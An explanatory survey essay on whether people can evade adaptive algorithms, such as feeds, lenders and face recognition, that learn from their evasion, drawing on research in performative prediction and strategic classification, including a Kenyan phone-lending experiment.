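# Whether Users Can Escape Adaptive Systems That Learn Their Avoidance Strategies

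## What it means to escape a system that learns from its users

An adaptive system is an algorithm that its operator, the platform, keeps updating with data about the behaviour of the people the algorithm acts on. Video feeds, music players, credit scores, ride-hailing apps and face-recognition services can all work this way. People practise evasion when they change their behaviour to alter what the system infers about them or does to them. Evasion is difficult because the platform then trains the system on the evasive behaviour too.

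Someone who enjoys cat videos in small doses might swipe past one they would happily watch because they expect that watching it will bring twenty more. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), participants in a music experiment described the same habit. One withheld the thumbs-up from songs they liked because "I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos", and nearly half said they plan ahead in some similar way on the apps they use.

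When someone swipes past a video, the platform can learn from the swipe. TikTok (2023) tells users that their interactions help its system gauge what they like and also "the content you'd prefer to skip". In *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, Pan, Chang and colleagues (2023) call skipping the easiest feedback to collect from short videos and describe a model that learns from it. So if a person skips cat videos they enjoy because they want fewer of them, the platform adjusts their feed partly based on those skips, which are a poor measure of how much the person enjoys cat videos but quite an accurate measure of what they want from the feed.

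### The feedback loop

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a recommendation system that ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, built to learn from users almost as they act. It goes round in four steps:

1. The system acts. A model on the serving machines ranks the available items and sends some to the user.
2. The user responds by watching, liking, buying or swiping past.
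3. The platform records the response. One queue logs the action and another holds the features, meaning the data that described the user and the item at that moment. A program pairs the two and writes out a training example.
4. The platform updates the model. A training machine reads the example and adjusts the model's parameters, and every few minutes the changed parameters go to the serving machines, where they shape the next round of recommendations.

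Older designs follow the same circuit with a longer wait, because they let data pile up in storage before they train on it.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the loop as a repeated game between a user and a platform, which makes it easier to see how one response changes the system's picture of that user. The platform keeps a list of possible user types and a weight on each. After every response, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a user of that type would have responded that way, then rescales the weights to sum to one (Bayes' rule). In the paper's running example, one type clicks only on horror films, one only on comedies, and one on either.

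Suppose the three weights start equal and every type clicks on half of the films it likes. The platform offers a comedy and the user ignores it. A horror-only user would always ignore a comedy, while each of the other two types would ignore it half the time, so the weights become 1/2 for the horror-only type and 1/4 for each of the others. One ignored film has moved the platform considerably closer to a horror feed, and the update is the same whether the user disliked the comedy or ignored it only to influence the platform.

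### Four aims of escape

Some people want to keep the system from inferring a fact, and one correct inference can be enough to defeat that aim. A participant in the 2024 study by Cen and colleagues made embarrassing searches only in a private browser window, for fear of the advertisements that would follow. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines tools such as Fawkes and LowKey, which make tiny changes to a person's photographs before they go online, so that a face-recognition model trained on them will fail to recognise the person in an ordinary picture.

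Other people care about the decision or price they get. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) gives the examples of borrowers who open extra credit accounts before applying for a loan and students who change schools to raise their class rank. Such a borrower may not mind what the lender knows, and needs the trick to work only once. Cen and colleagues (2023) note that Uber drivers have cancelled low-paying rides they would normally accept, after learning that the algorithm did not penalise them for it. Podimata also separates gaming from improvement. A student who studies harder changes the prediction by becoming a better candidate, and a school has no reason to stop that.

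A third aim is to avoid being steered. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who reads about a disease for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The feed may keep showing the disease even after the results turn out to be reassuring. Pushing back can work for a time. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated TikTok accounts programmed to prefer cooking videos. Cooking filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". But when accounts that had been skipping cooking started to watch it again, the topic came back in all five runs. Users therefore have to keep resisting for as long as they use the feed. Resistance can also work against secrecy, because pressing "Not Interested" gives the company that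 runs the feed information about the user's tastes.

Users can also leave altogether, whether or not they join a rival service. Some leave only partially, by keeping separate accounts for separate moods, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) mentions users who switched accounts after a platform had quietly restricted their posts. Leaving altogether immediately stops the platform from steering users and collecting new data on their behaviour, but it does not remove the data the platform already holds. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a face-recognition model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still reliably recognise them at 30. A person who quits every photo site can therefore remain identifiable.

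### Players, costs and who moves first

Most of the vocabulary for these contests comes from game theory. A naive user responds to each item or offer on its merits, while a strategic user also considers how the response will affect later ones. The manipulation cost is the money, time or enjoyment that the strategic user gives up by behaving differently, such as the pleasure the cat lover would have had from the video they did not watch. Podimata writes the user's overall payoff as the value of the outcome minus this cost. If a loan is worth 10 to an applicant, a disguise is worthwhile at a manipulation cost of 4 but not at 12, however well the disguise works.

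A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is already making a best response, so that nobody gains by changing alone. (Retraining has a related notion, the stable point: a model that already fits the behaviour it causes, so that further training leaves it as it is.)

The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action, and a follower sees it and responds. Research on loans and admissions usually makes the institution the leader. The lender publishes a rule, and each applicant looks at the rule and their own record and decides what to change before applying. As Podimata acknowledges, this gives applicants more knowledge than they usually have, because real people seldom know the full rule.

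Leading can be an advantage, as it is in the game shown in the table below. The numbers come from Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, and the user and feed are illustrative labels for Conitzer's abstract players. Each cell lists the user's payoff first and the platform's second. A broad feed benefits the platform only if the user clicks freely, and a narrow feed only if the user keeps to one genre.

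| | Broad feed | Narrow feed |
|---|---|---|
| User clicks freely | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| User keeps to one genre | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the user and the platform choose at the same time. Clicking freely is better for the user whichever feed appears (1 rather than 0 with the broad feed, 3 rather than 2 with the narrow one). The platform can predict this, so it picks the broad feed, and each side gets 1 in the only equilibrium. If the user instead commits first, visibly, to a single genre, the platform's best response is the narrow feed, and the user gets 2. If the platform chooses first, it picks the broad feed, because the narrow one would give it 0 when the user clicked freely, and the user again gets 1.

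The user can do better still by committing to a mixture. If they click freely 49% of the time and keep to one genre the other 51%, the narrow feed is still the platform's best response, and the user averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Mixtures closer to half and half bring the average closer to 2.5. That limit is the user's leader value, the payoff a player can secure by committing before the other side responds.

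The commitment has to be real. Conitzer notes that merely announcing a plan achieves nothing, because a user who had persuaded the platform to offer a narrow feed would gain 1 by going back on the plan, and the platform would anticipate this. People cannot sign a contract with a feed, but they can offer a track record, which the platform already keeps.

Leading helps in this game because the two sides' interests partly overlap. When their interests are directly opposed, a predictable leader loses. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A player who must choose a face and show it first loses every round to an opponent who looks before choosing. Tossing the coin instead leaves the opponent nothing to exploit, and both players break even in the long run.

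### The case that evasion is futile

People are bad at making random choices. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Labs, built machines that played matching pennies against their colleagues. Bailey, who wrote a browser game modelled on Shannon's machine, reports that Shannon thought people were a poor source of random behaviour and built such machines to demonstrate it. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both designs in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. They explain that Shannon's machine tracked only eight situations, defined by whether the opponent had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed sides in between. If the opponent had made the same move the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted that move again, and otherwise it guessed.

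A modern recommender has far more memory and more behaviour to observe, which strengthens the argument that escape is futile. To evade a system, a user must behave differently from how they otherwise would. If the difference follows any rule, such as skipping cat videos or liking the opposite of what they enjoy, it leaves a pattern in the data that the system can learn. Switching to a new rule only supplies more examples, including examples of how this user switches. Purely random behaviour would leave nothing to learn, but a user who chose videos at random would lose most of the benefit of using the recommender.

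Altered photographs become less likely to protect users over time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that users can't change an altered photograph once a company has copied it, so it must fool every later model, while the company can choose its training method afterwards. The company doesn't need to study the alteration, because it can wait for better technology. Fawkes, a tool for altering photographs, came out in July 2020, and a face-recognition method that appeared the following March defeated it.

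This argument looks close to decisive for photographs. It holds for adaptive systems in general only if they observe the evasion, can distinguish it from ordinary behaviour, gain by responding to it, and adapt before the user changes again.

Platforms don't observe everything their users do. An app logs a skip, but a search in a private window or a video watched on a friend's phone may never reach the data that trains the user's feed. Platforms can respond by recording more. A company that suspects its users of holding back likes can measure how fast they scroll, although Cen and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, expect users who find out to adjust their scrolling too.

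Even a complete record may not reveal which behaviour is evasion. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and Trattner observes that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. The cat lover's skip and a bored person's skip look alike in the log. Altered photographs are easier to catch. The altering tools are public, so a company can run them on its own pictures to learn what the alterations look like, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues detected altered pictures with near-perfect accuracy. Ambiguous behaviour may be the only protection for someone hiding an interest. Someone who only wants fewer cat videos hardly needs it, because they get what they want once the feed correctly predicts their skips and stops offering cats.

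That bears on the third assumption, that the platform gains by responding. In the 2023 model, a horror fan who also clicks on the few comedies they like ends up with a feed that is half comedy. If they skip those comedies, the feed becomes almost entirely horror. They see more films they enjoy, and the platform, which earns from clicks, does at least as well as before. The platform therefore has no motive to undo the evasion while it keeps the same algorithm. It may have one when it wants to change the algorithm, because clicks that users chose with the old algorithm in mind don't reliably predict how they will respond to a new one. A lender has more to lose from the start, because extra credit cards do not make a borrower more likely to repay, and every applicant who succeeds by gaming the score may cost it money.

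The final assumption, that faster updates let the platform move last, does not always hold. A system that refreshes its parameters every few minutes will outpace a person who rethinks their habits once a month. But someone who alters their own face in front of a camera, instead of altering photographs in advance, faces a model that the operator has already trained, and can choose a disguise to suit it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this kind of evasion favours the user, at least until the operator trains a new model and the user has to find another disguise.

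## Where repeated retraining settles

Evasion makes people's behaviour depend on the model that predicts it, and so do many ordinary reactions. Drivers crowd onto a road that a navigation app reports as clear, and viewers watch a video because the feed predicted they would and put it at the top. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when a platform keeps retraining a model on the behaviour it causes. The model can settle, alternate between versions or swing more and more widely. If it settles, the platform has in one sense caught up with the evasion, though the evasion may still have achieved its purpose.

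### A worked example

Suppose a film app predicts how many net likes (likes minus dislikes) its average user will give to horror films each month. If it predicted zero, the average would be 10. Users don't want the app to typecast them, however, and every extra point in the prediction lowers their average by half a point:

average behaviour = 10 − 0.5 × prediction

Each month the app predicts the last average it observed. If it starts by predicting 10, users respond with an average of 5. The app then predicts 5 and users respond with 7.5, so it predicts 7.5 and they respond with 6.25. Each retraining halves the distance to 6.67, where the predictions settle because users who face a prediction of 6.67 produce an average of 10 − 3.33 = 6.67.

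Now suppose users push back harder, so that each point in the prediction lowers their average by 1.2. Starting from 10, the next predictions are −2, 12.4, −4.9 and 15.9. A prediction of 4.55 would still come true, but the app never reaches it because each retraining overshoots and ends up 1.2 times as far away as before. If each point lowered the average by exactly 1, the predictions would alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

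### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues describe the users' side of the loop with a distribution map, which assigns to every possible model the data that people would produce if the platform used it. For a model with parameters θ, the map gives the distribution D(θ). In the example, the map is simply the equation above. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it causes:

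PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The loss, ℓ, measures how wrong a model is about one piece of data. A model is a stable point if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this model has caused. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself cause.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates these ideas to two kinds of game. At a stable point, the platform responds optimally to users' current behaviour, as in an ordinary equilibrium. At the optimum, it acts as the leader in a Stackelberg game, choosing its model with users' reactions in mind.

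In the worked example, 6.67 is both stable and optimal. The prediction changes users' average but not how much they vary around it. The only error the app can remove is therefore the gap between its prediction and that average, which is zero at 6.67.

The two points differ when a prediction can also make people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, adapted here to film viewers with illustrative numbers. Without any influence from predictions, 70% of one group would finish a horror film and 30% of another would. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling, so a prediction above 50% raises a group's rate by a fifth of the difference, and one below 50% lowers it by the same fraction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the resulting rates. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, although the resulting rates are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are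 exaggerated, but they make each group more uniform, which reduces the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways of reducing error. Learning fits the model to people as they currently behave, while steering moves people to where they are easier to predict. Ordinary retraining involves only learning. At a stable point, the data give the platform no reason to change its model and no information about what would happen under a different one, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

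### Why weak reactions let retraining converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map: how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that the points in one would have to travel to turn it into the other.
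- γ is the strong convexity of the loss: how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best-fitting model. A sharp curve holds the best fit in place.
- β is the smoothness of the loss: the most that a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. The larger it is, the harder a shift in the data can pull on the best fit.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart. The data they cause differ by at most εd. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd, which moves the best-fitting model by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, retraining is a contraction, so repeated rounds bring every starting model toward the same model, which retraining leaves unchanged. In the worked example γ equals β, so the condition is that users push back by less than one point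 per point of prediction.

Weak reactions also keep the stable point close to the optimum, but strong or sudden ones can leave no stable point. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1, and users never watch if the prediction is 1/2 or more and always watch if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no prediction comes true. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some prediction always comes true if outcomes stay within fixed bounds and respond to predictions without sudden jumps.

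Perdomo and colleagues tried out their theorem on a simulated lender. They took the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a model on ten features. The simulated applicants could alter three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. Each applicant shifted these features in the direction that lowered their predicted risk, by an amount proportional to the sensitivity, which the researchers varied. The shifts had no effect on who defaulted. (This is strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction.)

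The lender's model settled after a few retrainings at low sensitivity but never settled at high sensitivity. Full retraining met the theorem's formal condition only at a sensitivity of 0.01, but the model also settled at some sensitivities that did not meet it. The researchers also tried a lender that adjusts its model by one small step per round. This version converged at low sensitivities, even though none of them met the separate condition for that method. The borrowers' records were real, but their reactions were simulated, so the results do not show how sensitive actual applicants are.

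### What a stable point means for an evader

Once the film app settles at 6.67, it predicts its users correctly, but users who would have given horror 10 net likes now give it 6.67, and the app recommends films accordingly. Retraining has built the evasion into the model rather than undoing it. If users stopped pushing back, their average would return to 10, and further retraining would bring the predictions back to 10 as well.

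That suits someone who only wanted less horror, but it is less safe for someone who wanted to hide that they like it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies responses of this form, a fixed part plus a multiple of the prediction, and shows that three successive predictions are enough to separate the two parts. The app's predictions were 10, 5 and 7.5. The first change was −5 and the second was +2.5, so users must lower their response by 0.5 for each extra point predicted, and with no prediction to resist they would give 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The same calculation works on the sequence that diverges, so users can't hide by making the predictions swing. It stops working once the predictions settle, because there are no changes to compare, and it can mislead the app if users change how they push back between rounds.

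Hardt's formulas also imply that resisting all predictions at the same rate lowers every score but leaves the order of recommendations unchanged, while resisting only some of them can change the order. Suppose users would otherwise rate horror 10 and comedy 6. If they resist both at a rate of 0.5, the predictions settle at 6.67 and 4, and horror still ranks first. If they resist only horror, at a rate of 0.8, horror settles at 5.56 while comedy stays at 6 and ranks first.

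Reaching a stable point does not show that users are better off, because its definition includes the platform's loss but not the users' manipulation cost. A population that would give horror 6.67 whatever the app predicted has the same stable point as one that is holding back a third of its likes, and the app observes the same average from both. Repeated retraining can also settle on a harmful outcome. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, and the rate makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on such loans, the model may predict defaults accurately partly because it helps to cause them.

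### Stability when reactions are strong

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) largely rules out the possibility that users could escape a platform by reacting so strongly that it never settles. In the paper, the platform can use a mixture of models, picking one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture causes.

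Their theorem covers any no-regret learner, an algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best single fixed model in hindsight. This guarantee holds for any data, including data people produce in reaction to the algorithm's latest model. So after enough rounds, no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that the successive models caused, which is what it means for a mixture of those models to be stable. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, but it requires a loss for which a no-regret algorithm exists, and the standard algorithms require a convex loss.

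One such algorithm retrains on the whole history instead of the latest round. In the worked example, this makes the predictions settle even when users push back by 1.2. If the app predicts the average of everything it has observed so far, its predictions run 10, −2, 5.2, 4.7 and 4.6, and approach 4.55, which it could never reach by retraining on the latest round alone. Farina and Perdomo show that the same method works for users who always do the opposite of what the app predicts. The predictions approach 1/2, which is also the performative optimum in that case. A stable solution isn't always this good for the platform, and in the worst cases it has the highest possible performative risk.

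A platform can also stabilise the loop by penalising large predictions during training (regularisation). In Hardt's version, a penalty of 0.5 makes the app divide each new prediction by 1.5. If users push back by 1.2, its predictions settle at 3.7, which is too low because the users' actual average is 5.6. Hardt gives a formula for correcting the predictions. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that heavier penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

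They also show why allowing mixtures helps. If the platform must use a single model, finding a stable one is PPAD-complete just above the old threshold. This means it is as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even with squared error and straight-line responses like those of the film app's users, once the model has many parameters that must each stay within a fixed range. A platform that learns only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

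These are worst cases, so evaders can't rely on them. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding a stable point may be easier in ordinary strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a better decision, but they leave the question open.

A practical drawback of mixtures is that the platform has to deploy many models and observe how people respond to each. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large social media platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With their earlier method, the number of releases grows as a power of the accuracy required. With their new method, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy, and they prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. This is an exponential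 reduction, but a recommender with millions of parameters would still need far more than a few dozen releases.

### Several platforms learning from the same people

A person who is tired of horror on one app may also skip it on another, so one company's model can change the data that a rival trains on. Suppose two film apps have the same users, and each point that either app predicts lowers the average on both by 0.6. Either app's predictions would settle if it were the only one, because 0.6 is below one. But when both apps raise their predictions by a point, the average falls by 1.2, so the predictions don't settle. If both start at 10, they go to −2, 12.4, −4.9 and so on, as before.

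*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general condition under which repeated retraining settles. It uses a table with a row and a column for each platform, where each entry is an upper limit on how far one platform's model can move another's best-fitting model. The table's spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows each time it passes through the whole network. If the spectral radius is below one, repeated retraining brings all the platforms to a single stable equilibrium.

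The new condition is less strict than an older one that *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) still uses. The older condition assigns each platform one number for how strongly all the models together affect it, and requires the squares of these numbers to sum to less than one. Nine apps in a ring, each affecting only the next with a strength of 0.5, fail this condition because the squares sum to 2.25. The apps still converge, because the spectral radius is only 0.5.

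Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems above the threshold in which every learning method that relies on a platform's own observations accumulates losses for a long period. They don't show that every system above the threshold behaves this way. Farina and Perdomo's theorem also extends to several platforms. If each runs a no-regret learner, the mixture of their joint histories is stable, however strongly the platforms affect one another.

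### How well the assumptions fit real platforms

The original theorem requires people to react weakly and smoothly, and researchers who have since extended it doubt that people do. Hardt argues that real models influence people too much for the effect to be treated as a small correction, and Farina and Perdomo call the old restrictions "patently false in practice". Reactions jump whenever someone acts on a cutoff. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, and their actual chance changes abruptly at that level. A lender that approves everyone above a certain score creates a similar jump, because applicants just below the line have a strong reason to alter their records that those just above it lack.

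The theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which gives it a single lowest point. This generally isn't true of the neural networks behind modern feeds. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) adapts the framework by letting people's behaviour depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic because users encounter only the predictions, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions.

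For evasion, the most doubtful assumption is that people have no memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that in the basic framework people react to every model as if it were their first. Real users remember how a feed responded to them last year, and they learn new evasion tactics. Hardt shows that even if reactions keep changing, the starting point of retraining eventually stops affecting the model, provided the reactions are weak enough or the penalty in training is large enough. The model may still never settle. If the reactions repeat in a cycle, the predictions eventually do too.

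Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to people whose behaviour depends on the entire history of models. In that setting, the guarantee is only that no single fixed model would have done noticeably better on average over the whole period. If users keep finding new ways to evade, every fixed model may do badly, so a platform can meet that standard while predicting them poorly.

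## Evading a decision rule that expects evasion

Retraining responds to evasion only after it has happened. A platform can instead predict how people would respond to each rule it might use, and choose the rule that will work best once they have responded. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of this. In its opening example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school, but if a school admitted children on that basis, parents could buy "an attic full of unread books". The school has to decide how much weight to give to books, knowing that parents will react to its decision.

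### A cut-off that allows for evasion

In this game, the platform publishes its rule first, and people then adjust to it. Their adjustments do not make them better qualified, so the platform looks for the rule that most accurately judges people as they were before adjusting.

Suppose a lender gives applicants scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those who start at 0.6 or above are qualified, meaning they would repay. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2.

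If the lender ignores evasion and sets the cut-off at 0.6, everyone who starts above 0.4 can get a loan. The lender wrongly accepts the 20% of applicants who start between 0.4 and 0.6. If it moves the cut-off to 0.8, only applicants who start at 0.6 or above find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, so the lender accepts exactly the qualified applicants.

Evasion no longer gets anyone a loan that an accurate lender would have refused. But qualified applicants can't stop evading, because someone who starts at 0.7 and leaves their score alone will now be turned down. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar trap, which economists call signal jamming, in a 1982 model of managers who work harder to seem more talented. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so they judge talent as accurately as they would have without it. But a manager who stopped would seem less talented than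 they are.

The evasion still hides where some applicants started. Those who started anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 all end up at exactly 0.8, so the lender can't tell which of them only just qualified. This doesn't matter if the lender only has to accept or reject them, but it would if the lender also wanted to charge riskier borrowers more.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a single cut-off is also enough when people have many features, provided that manipulation costs are separable. Costs are separable if every combination of features has a price and changing to another combination costs the difference, or nothing if the new one is cheaper. Moving from 50 books to 100, for example, costs as much as 50 books. Anyone who can afford to change to the cheapest accepted combination can get in, whatever else the rule accepts, so the platform loses nothing by ranking all combinations by price and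 accepting everything above a certain point. It can find a nearly optimal cut-off efficiently from a sample of people whose qualifications it knows, even if the true pattern of who is qualified is too complicated to learn efficiently.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs unrealistic because they imply that, between any two combinations of features, a person can switch in at least one direction for free. That is plausible for the number of books someone owns, since anyone can throw books away, but not for their job or address.

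Hardt and colleagues show that when costs aren't separable, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture in computer science is false. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the more modest goal of finding a rule that the platform can't improve by changing a single decision is also hard in the worst case.

A rough estimate of the burden of evasion may still be useful in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned by hand how much of a burden each change would be to a spammer. Removing a link was a large burden, because the message might then serve no purpose, while changing the number of words was a small one. They then simulated, rather than observed, how spammers would alter their messages to get past their filter and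 a standard one. Their filter performed better even when the spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed burdens were substantially wrong.

### When some people can evade more easily

Now suppose that only half of the loan applicants (the movers), spread evenly across the scores, can raise their score. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender wrongly accepts the movers who start between 0.4 and 0.6, who are 10% of all applicants. With a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no mistakes about movers but wrongly rejects the non-movers between 0.6 and 0.8, who are also 10% of applicants. With a cut-off of 0.7, it wrongly accepts 5% of applicants and wrongly rejects another 5%. No cut-off brings the total below 10%, because the correct cut-off for movers is 0.2 higher than the correct one for non-movers, and the lender can't tell the two groups apart.

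So a platform can fully correct for evasion when everyone finds it equally easy, but not when ability varies in ways it can't observe. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reach the same conclusion for rules that score people by adding up weighted features. If everyone is equally good at gaming the rule, they all shift their behaviour by the same amount, and the platform can subtract it. If they aren't, a high score may indicate a good candidate or just someone who is good at gaming the rule. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this muddled information.

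Frankel and Kartik argue in *Improving Information* that a platform should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than would seem best once the data are in. People then have less to gain from gaming the rule, so their behaviour remains more informative. But the platform will later be tempted to increase the weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest that Google or a government agency may be able to resist this temptation. In a competitive credit market, however, lenders end up using the data in whatever way is best after the fact, and it might take regulation or collusion to make their decisions more accurate.

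Unequal ability to game a decision rule can help the platform. Björkegren and colleagues point out that gaming is useful evidence if the people who are good at it are also the ones the platform wants to select. For instance, an employer looking for software skills might not mind hiring applicants who worked out how to beat its online test.

### Who bears the cost

In the example where every applicant can move, a fifth of them raise their scores by an average of 0.1 whether the cut-off is 0.6 or 0.8, so the total effort spent on manipulation is the same. That effort falls on unqualified applicants when the cut-off is 0.6 and on qualified applicants when it is 0.8.

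In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and co-authors proved that this is a general problem in their model. When an institution makes its rule stricter to counteract gaming, any benefit to the institution comes with a higher social burden, which is the cost to qualified people of being accepted. In the example, the average burden on qualified applicants rises from zero to a quarter of the value of the loan. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that social burden includes effort that qualified people would need to make but don't, and instead counts only the effort people actually make. The choice matters for the non-movers between 0.6 and 0.8, who spend nothing on evasion under a cut-off of 0.8 only because no amount of spending would get them a loan.

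In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, also from 2019, Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied two groups, one of which can manipulate the system more easily than the other. They found that the platform's best rule wrongly accepts some members of that group and wrongly rejects some members of the other. A cut-off of 0.7 does this in the lending example. If richer applicants find it easier to raise their scores, the lender will favour them without asking about wealth.

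They also found that helping the disadvantaged group to compete can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the lender. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 0.6, and a charity then teaches the non-movers how to raise their scores. Once everyone can do this, the lender can eliminate its errors by raising the cut-off to 0.8. The former non-movers gain no loans, since those above 0.6 were already getting them, but those between 0.6 and 0.8 now have to raise their scores to qualify. The original movers have to raise their scores further to get a loan, or can no longer get one.

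### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a rule of this kind on people who had a real reason to game it. Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time of the study, 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding, and borrowers had begun to learn what the apps rewarded. The paper recounts a news report of a fraudster who spent months generating data with 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

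The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, though not the content of their calls or messages. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed the researchers how they normally used their phones.
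2. In other weeks, the app paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent. Their responses showed how costly each behaviour was to manipulate.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom it judged to be, for example, high earners. It used either a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" rule that took the measured costs into account. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to predict. Others saw the formula and could use sliders to work out what different behaviour would earn them.

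Participants found it much easier to change how many texts they sent than how many calls they made, and easier to change outgoing messages than incoming ones. Gaming was also 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th, so this was a case of muddled information.

High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The standard rule for income therefore added 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule still added 0.542 cents per call but subtracted only 0.107 cents per text. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were slightly harder to manipulate.

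The table shows the typical error in predicting income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The error is measured as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The average payment was about $3.

| | Participants saw only the target | Participants saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Publishing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23%. A platform that switched from a secret standard rule to a published robust one would increase its error by only 8%. In the 2025 version of the paper, the increases are 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the size of the second is quite uncertain.

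The experiment is good evidence that a platform can measure how easily people manipulate different behaviours and use the results to build a better rule. It is weaker evidence of how well a lender with a strong predictor would cope, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' incomes, and the typical error was larger than the average payment. The estimates of gaming are also imprecise. Participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts in a week, as the formula encouraged, but the standard errors were 9 and 15. Those who saw only the target seem to have guessed wrongly, making fewer calls and sending more texts, though these estimates are just as noisy.

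Few companies could run such an experiment every time they changed a rule. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried estimating the costs by asking people hypothetical questions instead. For the published income rule, their model predicts an error of $3.88 with the standard method, $3.64 with costs from the survey and $3.59 with costs from the experiment. The survey captured about four-fifths of the predicted improvement. For the intelligence rule, it captured none, but even the costs from the experiment barely improved that rule.

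### Secret rules

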